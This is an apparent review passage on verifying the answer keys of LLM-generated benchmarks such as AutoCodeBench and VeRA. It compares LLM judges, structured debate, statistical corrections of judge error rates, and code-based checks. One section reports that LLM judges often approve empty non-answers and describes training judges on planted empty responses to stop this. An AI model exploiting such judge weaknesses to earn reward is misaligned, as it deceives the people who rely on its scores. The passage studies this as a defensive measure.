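Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated the 3,920 programming problems in *AutoCodeBench*, which span 20 languages, by working backwards from the solution. A DeepSeek model turned a piece of real code into a self-contained program and then wrote test inputs. Running the program on these inputs produced the expected outputs. Finally, the model wrote the problem that the program was supposed to solve.

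This order guarantees that the expected outputs are right for the program, but not that they are right for the problem, so the most likely fault, as in VeRA, is a question that does not match its code. A second DeepSeek model looked for such mismatches by checking, for example, whether the tests used the same function names as the problem and whether they tested anything the problem had not asked for. Chou and colleagues did not test this model with deliberately planted mismatches.

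Six professional annotators examined problems in six of the languages and found 87.6% of the problems valid. They could see each problem's tests and the critic's comments as they worked. Since the critic had approved every problem they saw, its comments may have made them more lenient. For most of the other 14 languages, the team translated existing problems, which may have faults of their own that this audit could not find.

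Even when 87.6% of the problems are valid, the invalid ones can distort the results. The models that Chou and colleagues tested could together solve only about two-thirds of the problems in these six languages. The team reasonably treats the gap between that figure and 87.6% as room for improvement. But if no model solved an invalid problem, invalid problems make up more than a third of the unsolved ones. Anyone using the unsolved problems to learn what models cannot do would then be including many that nobody can solve.

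Without the critic, a larger share of the benchmark's problems would probably have been broken. Before it ran, the team had removed problems that a small model solved ten times out of ten, which left a larger share of broken ones in the pool. The critic's filter then raised the scores of all five models that the team tracked by 5 to 8 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score rose from 17.1% to 22.0%, so the filter must have removed at least a fifth of the problems, even if it removed only ones that this model had failed. The scores cannot show how many of the removed problems were broken and how many were merely hard, because a critic that rejected whatever it could not follow would also raise scores.

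### Why the rates do not form a ranking

| Items | How people checked them | Sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, hardened | Six experts solved 2,299 without seeing the code | 75.4%, or 95.1% after repair |
| Cheng and colleagues, equivalent | Experts checked 209 | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | The researchers checked 80 | 92.5% |
| Chou and colleagues | Six annotators saw the tests and the critic's comments | 87.6% |

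The one pipeline that planted wrong answers had the worst result in a first audit, but it would be unfair to rank it below the others on that basis. Its auditors followed the strictest procedure. They had to solve the problems themselves, which reveals faults that people miss when they read a finished solution. The problems were also much harder than a typical multiple-choice question, both for the people who checked them and for the models that wrote them.

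A finished benchmark's error rate depends as much on the share of candidates that were faulty before the check as on the check itself. Suppose a check keeps 90% of sound items and 25% of faulty ones. If 3% of the candidates are faulty, fewer than 1% of the items that pass are faulty. If half the candidates are faulty, 22% of the items that pass are faulty. Theologitis and colleagues generated database claims that were close to the first case, with four problems in 150 before their panel of judges had removed anything. VeRA's hardened items may be closer to the second. A low error rate in a finished benchmark can therefore reflect a careful judge or an easy writing task, and an audit of only the items that passed cannot show which.

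The audits also differ in what they count as a faulty item. Chou and colleagues considered an item valid if its tests were correct and matched the problem. Yuan and colleagues counted a multiple-choice question as faulty if it had no correct option, a fault that a question with a free numerical answer can't have. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of conversations, and each label records which conversation in the pair contains the planted flaw. People found some faulty labels there too.

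Cheng and colleagues ran their check only with planted noise answers, so their audit shows how many faults remained, but not how many there would have been if the judge had seen only the proposed answers. To measure what the noise answers contribute, a builder would have to run the same judge on the same candidates with and without them, then audit the candidates that pass in each case.

Part of that comparison may need no new trials. VeRA's code stores every verdict separately, so the team could check which of the 2,299 items the judge accepted both times it saw the proposed answer and which it accepted only once. If the faults are concentrated among the split verdicts, requiring two acceptances would remove many of them with little downside. If they are just as common among items with five expected verdicts out of five, the judge was making the same mistakes as the programs, and no rule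 for counting its verdicts would have helped. The stored verdicts on rejected candidates would show which ones failed only because of the planted answers, and an audit of a few hundred of those would show how many were worth keeping.

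## Other ways to check an answer

If a judge makes the same mistakes as the answer program, counting its verdicts differently does not help. The builder then needs another kind of check, and Cheng and colleagues tried one.

### Structured debate

Cheng and colleagues tested debate in the side study in which GPT-5.2 judged 195 candidate answers, 58 right and 137 wrong. The answers were to 58 problems in combinatorics, number theory and algebra. Each problem had one right answer, which the team had checked by hand, and two or three wrong ones. The single judge gave one verdict on each answer.

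In the debate, the same model played five roles, also at low reasoning effort. One agent checked the algebra, one checked whether the theorems applied, one solved the problem independently, one looked at boundary cases, and one cross-checked the result numerically or symbolically. Each agent listed ways the answer could be wrong, ran its own check, considered the strongest opposing argument, and recorded whether the evidence supported the answer, refuted it or was insufficient.

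The agents then see the vote tally, a digest of their disagreements and messages from one another. In each round, every agent must respond to an opposing claim and run a new check. The debate lasts up to five rounds, but a unanimous vote can end it after two. The system accepts an answer if at least three agents say the evidence supports it.

| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
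| Right answers accepted (of 58) | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are right) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every answer classified correctly (of 58) | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Model calls per answer | 1 | up to 25 |

The single judge was a weak baseline because it also rejected nearly half of the right answers. The debate still rejected more than a third of them. Some solutions were too hard to check, some agents raised mistaken objections, and mixed evidence left some answers with too few votes.

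Precision also depends on the share of right answers in the test set, which was only 30%. If 80% were right, as might be the case for a decent generator, wrong answers would make up 7.9% of those the single judge accepts and 0.9% of those the debate accepts. The debate would still be a large improvement, provided both systems handled the generator's mistakes as well as they handled these 137.

The bigger problem is the unequal number of calls. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge it and credit the gain to the exchange and the extra calls together. They don't report testing 25 separate verdicts, the five roles without any exchange, or one call at high reasoning effort. Using 25 separate verdicts would probably not have closed the gap, because a model tends to repeat its errors on the same item. Using the five roles without an exchange might have closed it, since one of them solves the problem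 from scratch.

Debate has looked less impressive in comparisons with equal budgets. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models on maths, knowledge and commonsense questions. It compared a three-round debate between three copies of a model with a vote that took the most common of nine independent answers from the same model. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on the three tasks that left room for improvement, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Debate tied with the nine-answer vote on three of the four automatically scored tasks and lost by 2.3 points on the other. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because each copy had to reread the others' answers.

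Those models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar result for small models used as judges. The best debate reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the same model judging alone and 89.6% for the best single judge.

Debate also makes agreement less informative. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct. On the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than a point. More than 96% of the changed verdicts followed the majority the judge had been shown. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them the other verdicts produced about four-fifths of the rise. Before the debate, about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions had at least one dissenting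 vote, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

VeRA's debate did raise accuracy, from 73% to 88%, perhaps because its agents had to run a new check in each round. Even so, builders who use debate should save the agents' verdicts from before the first exchange, since disagreement among them shows which items need a human check. Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing the judge in noise discrimination with a debate, but with five trials per item, that could take up to 125 calls.

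### Correcting the total

Sometimes a builder only needs to know how many answers are right, for instance to choose between two generators or to decide whether a set is worth auditing. A judge's approval rate can give that number if the builder knows how often the judge errs. Jain and colleagues start from this equation, in which P is the share of answers the judge approves and g is the share that are really right:

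P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

The first term covers right answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it accepts. Solving for g gives

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% approves 94.4% of the answers. Then the estimate g is 0.194 / 0.21, or 92.4%. If the judge approves 90% instead, g falls to 71.4%. A difference of 4.4 points in approvals becomes 21 points in the estimate because the formula divides by 0.21.

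Small errors grow in the same way. With 1,000 answers, chance alone can move this judge's approval rate by about 1.4 points in either direction, which moves g by about 6.8 points. For a judge with a TPR and a TNR of 95%, g would move by only about 2.2 points. If the builder believes this judge's TPR is 94% when it is actually 96%, the formula gives an impossible g of 102%.

Jain and colleagues used 14 models as judges instead of one. Each model judged all 14 models' comments on student programs, which gave 196 approval rates. From these they estimated 42 unknowns: g for each model's comments, and the TPR and TNR of each model as a judge. Fitting the approval rates alone tends to overestimate g, so they also penalised estimates that differed from the values found by human labelling. The penalty weighs errors in the TNR ten times as heavily as errors in the TPR.

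Without human-labelled sets, the maximum error in g was 15.8 percentage points. With five labelled sets it was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for their best veto rule. However, they had only six labelled sets, so calibrating on five left one for testing. The 1.2 is therefore an average of single errors, so it looks better than a maximum over several sets would. The method also depends on slow human labelling.

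This method corrects the count of right answers but cannot identify the wrong ones for the builder to remove. In the example above, the judge approves 944 of 1,000 answers, and the corrected estimate is that 924 are right. That leaves about 76 wrong answers, of which the judge probably approved about 57.

Noise answers can provide the TNR only if the judge rejects them as often as it rejects the generator's real mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of noise answers made by slightly shifting numbers, but rejects only 60% of the generator's mistakes. If 80% of the proposed answers are right, the judge approves 84% of all proposed answers. With the TNR from the noise answers, the formula estimates that 12% of the answers are wrong, when the true figure is 20%.

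### When the correction makes things worse

Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every generator, and they call this a strong assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's lead, in points, as estimated using two judges.

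| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw approval rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw approval rates put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR + TNR − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so no single pair of error rates could fit both Gemma and Qwen. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but made the estimates too uncertain to be useful.

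PPI++ starts from the accuracy people measured on a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust it. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is poor. PPI++ was the only method here to put Gemma ahead, though it overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring TPR + TNR − 1 separately for each model before trusting a comparison. This can reveal an unreliable comparison, but a good result does not guarantee a reliable one. In maths, the values were reasonable and similar for both models. The models' accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge. A builder comparing two generators faces the same risk, especially if one of them is related to the judge.

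In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in the correction to reduce its random error when human labels are scarce. They estimate the judge's error rates and the share of wrong answers together, but keep the error rates within ranges that the labelled examples support. The ranges narrow as people label more. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than its strongest competitor.

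### Training a judge on planted wrong answers

A builder can also use planted answers to train a judge instead of testing it. To stop judges from approving empty responses, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini states that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection, but gives no answer. The team added these sentences to 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had graded against reference answers. They then trained two models on the combined set, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, and called them Master-RMs.

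An earlier judge used the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same 160,000 graded responses, without the planted ones, so the two effects can be separated.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained on planted ones as well | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

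Most of the average improvement came from ordinary graded responses, and the planted examples mainly fixed the remaining weaknesses. They did not make the judge noticeably too strict. The training generalised to some extent, since none of the ten empty responses in the test appeared in the training data, and some, such as a blank space, look nothing like a first sentence. The training also required little human labour, because models wrote and labelled the examples.

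These judges need a reference answer, so they can grade a model's response against a key but cannot check the key itself. A builder could train a judge that needs no reference in a similar way, perhaps using VeRA's equivalent variants as right answers and typical mistakes as wrong ones. This might make the judge less likely to approve answers when it is uncertain, but not necessarily better at solving hard problems. Training on shifted numbers would also make noise discrimination less useful, because the judge might learn to recognise the noise without doing the maths.

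### Comparing two answers with code

When an expert or a second model solves an item, the builder has to decide whether the new answer matches the proposed one. Plain string comparison can treat 6.79 and 6.79 Nm as different answers even when the question asks for newton metres. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) uses small code modules for such comparisons. Each module returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and a language model decides when all of them abstain. The modules come from recurring errors on 5,000 training examples, and the system adds one only if it introduces no new errors on those examples.

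Adding the modules raised average accuracy on four tests from 91.3% to 93.1% and reduced calls to the language model by 32%. None of the modules' decisions contradicted the tests' labels.

AutoVerifier assumes that the reference answer is right, so it cannot find a wrong one by itself. But it can keep differences in format from looking like wrong answers when a builder compares independent solutions. The remaining disagreements are also worth reading. The team examined 80 by hand and found that 53 came from labelling problems or ambiguity and 27 from the system's own errors. Some of the ambiguity is in the questions. For example, 1 + 3.14 can count as 1 + π only if the question doesn't require an exact answer, so a generated question should state the precision it requires.

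### Computable answers

Cheng and colleagues expect their method to work wherever code can compute the answer from structured inputs. Besides competition maths, this includes code reasoning, constraint puzzles, quantitative science and plans that a program can validate. If such an item has a known answer, seed anchoring is the obvious first check.

A promising next step is to have a different model write a second program from the question alone. For the question about even two-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9, this program could test all 90 two-digit numbers. On harder problems, a slow but simple program can often check a faster one on small values. Running both programs on thousands of draws takes little compute and needs no judge, although both may rest on the same misreading of the question.

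The auditors of VeRA's hardened items found three kinds of fault, and each calls for a different check. Some programs mishandled a boundary, which a second program could expose. Some questions allowed two readings, so models or people who interpret the question independently might disagree. Other questions used values that made the intended challenge trivial. The answer to such a question can still be correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

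Debate uses many model calls, so it makes most sense for the remaining hard items, where a single judge rejects many correct answers. The audit results suggest that people should still solve hardened items before those items enter a benchmark.

### Short factual answers

A program cannot compute who founded a company, so checking that answer requires evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 real-world claims. For each claim, they gave the models evidence collected by human annotators, mixed with unrelated passages. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

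A single 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, and a vote of five readings was right on 196. The team also built a "Tribunal", in which two roles collect quotations for and against the claim, code confirms that the quotations are real, and an auditor judges each one. Code then derives a verdict or abstains. Alone, the Tribunal was right on only 164 claims because it abstained on almost half. Using its verdict where it reached one, and the judge's elsewhere, gave 195 correct answers. This combination did no better than the vote and took a similar amount of computation.

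A builder may care more about the claims on which both methods agree. The judge gave a definite verdict on 203 claims, and 75% of those verdicts were right. The judge and the Tribunal reached the same verdict on 132, and Pavlíček and colleagues' counts imply that 114 of these (86%) were right. Discarding the other claims removes many errors, but one wrong answer in seven is still far too many for an answer key.

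The models in this test were small, and stronger ones should do better. Still, the safest approach is to generate each question from a passage, keep the passage with the item, and show it to the judge. The judge must also rely on the passage. When the team removed the relevant evidence, the judges and Tribunals still reached definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

Conceptual multiple-choice questions are harder to check, because often no single passage is enough to confirm the answer. Cheng and colleagues made 871 variants of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and had language models validate the answers. Average accuracy was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. The similar scores are weak evidence that few of the variants' answer keys are wrong. Many wrong keys would normally lower accuracy, but easier questions could offset the drop. Cheng and colleagues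 report these results separately from those for their computable items.

### Open-ended answers

An essay, a summary or feedback on a student's program can have many acceptable versions, so the benchmark has no single answer to check. A builder can ask people to grade a sample and use a statistical correction to estimate the quality of the rest. Of these corrections, PPI++ seems the safest when the judge is weak, because it relies mainly on the human grades. If every item needs a reliable label, people have to grade every item, but they can start with the ones on which LLM judges disagree.

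Software can check every step of a mathematical proof without a judge if someone writes the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the question in ordinary language, because the two may differ.
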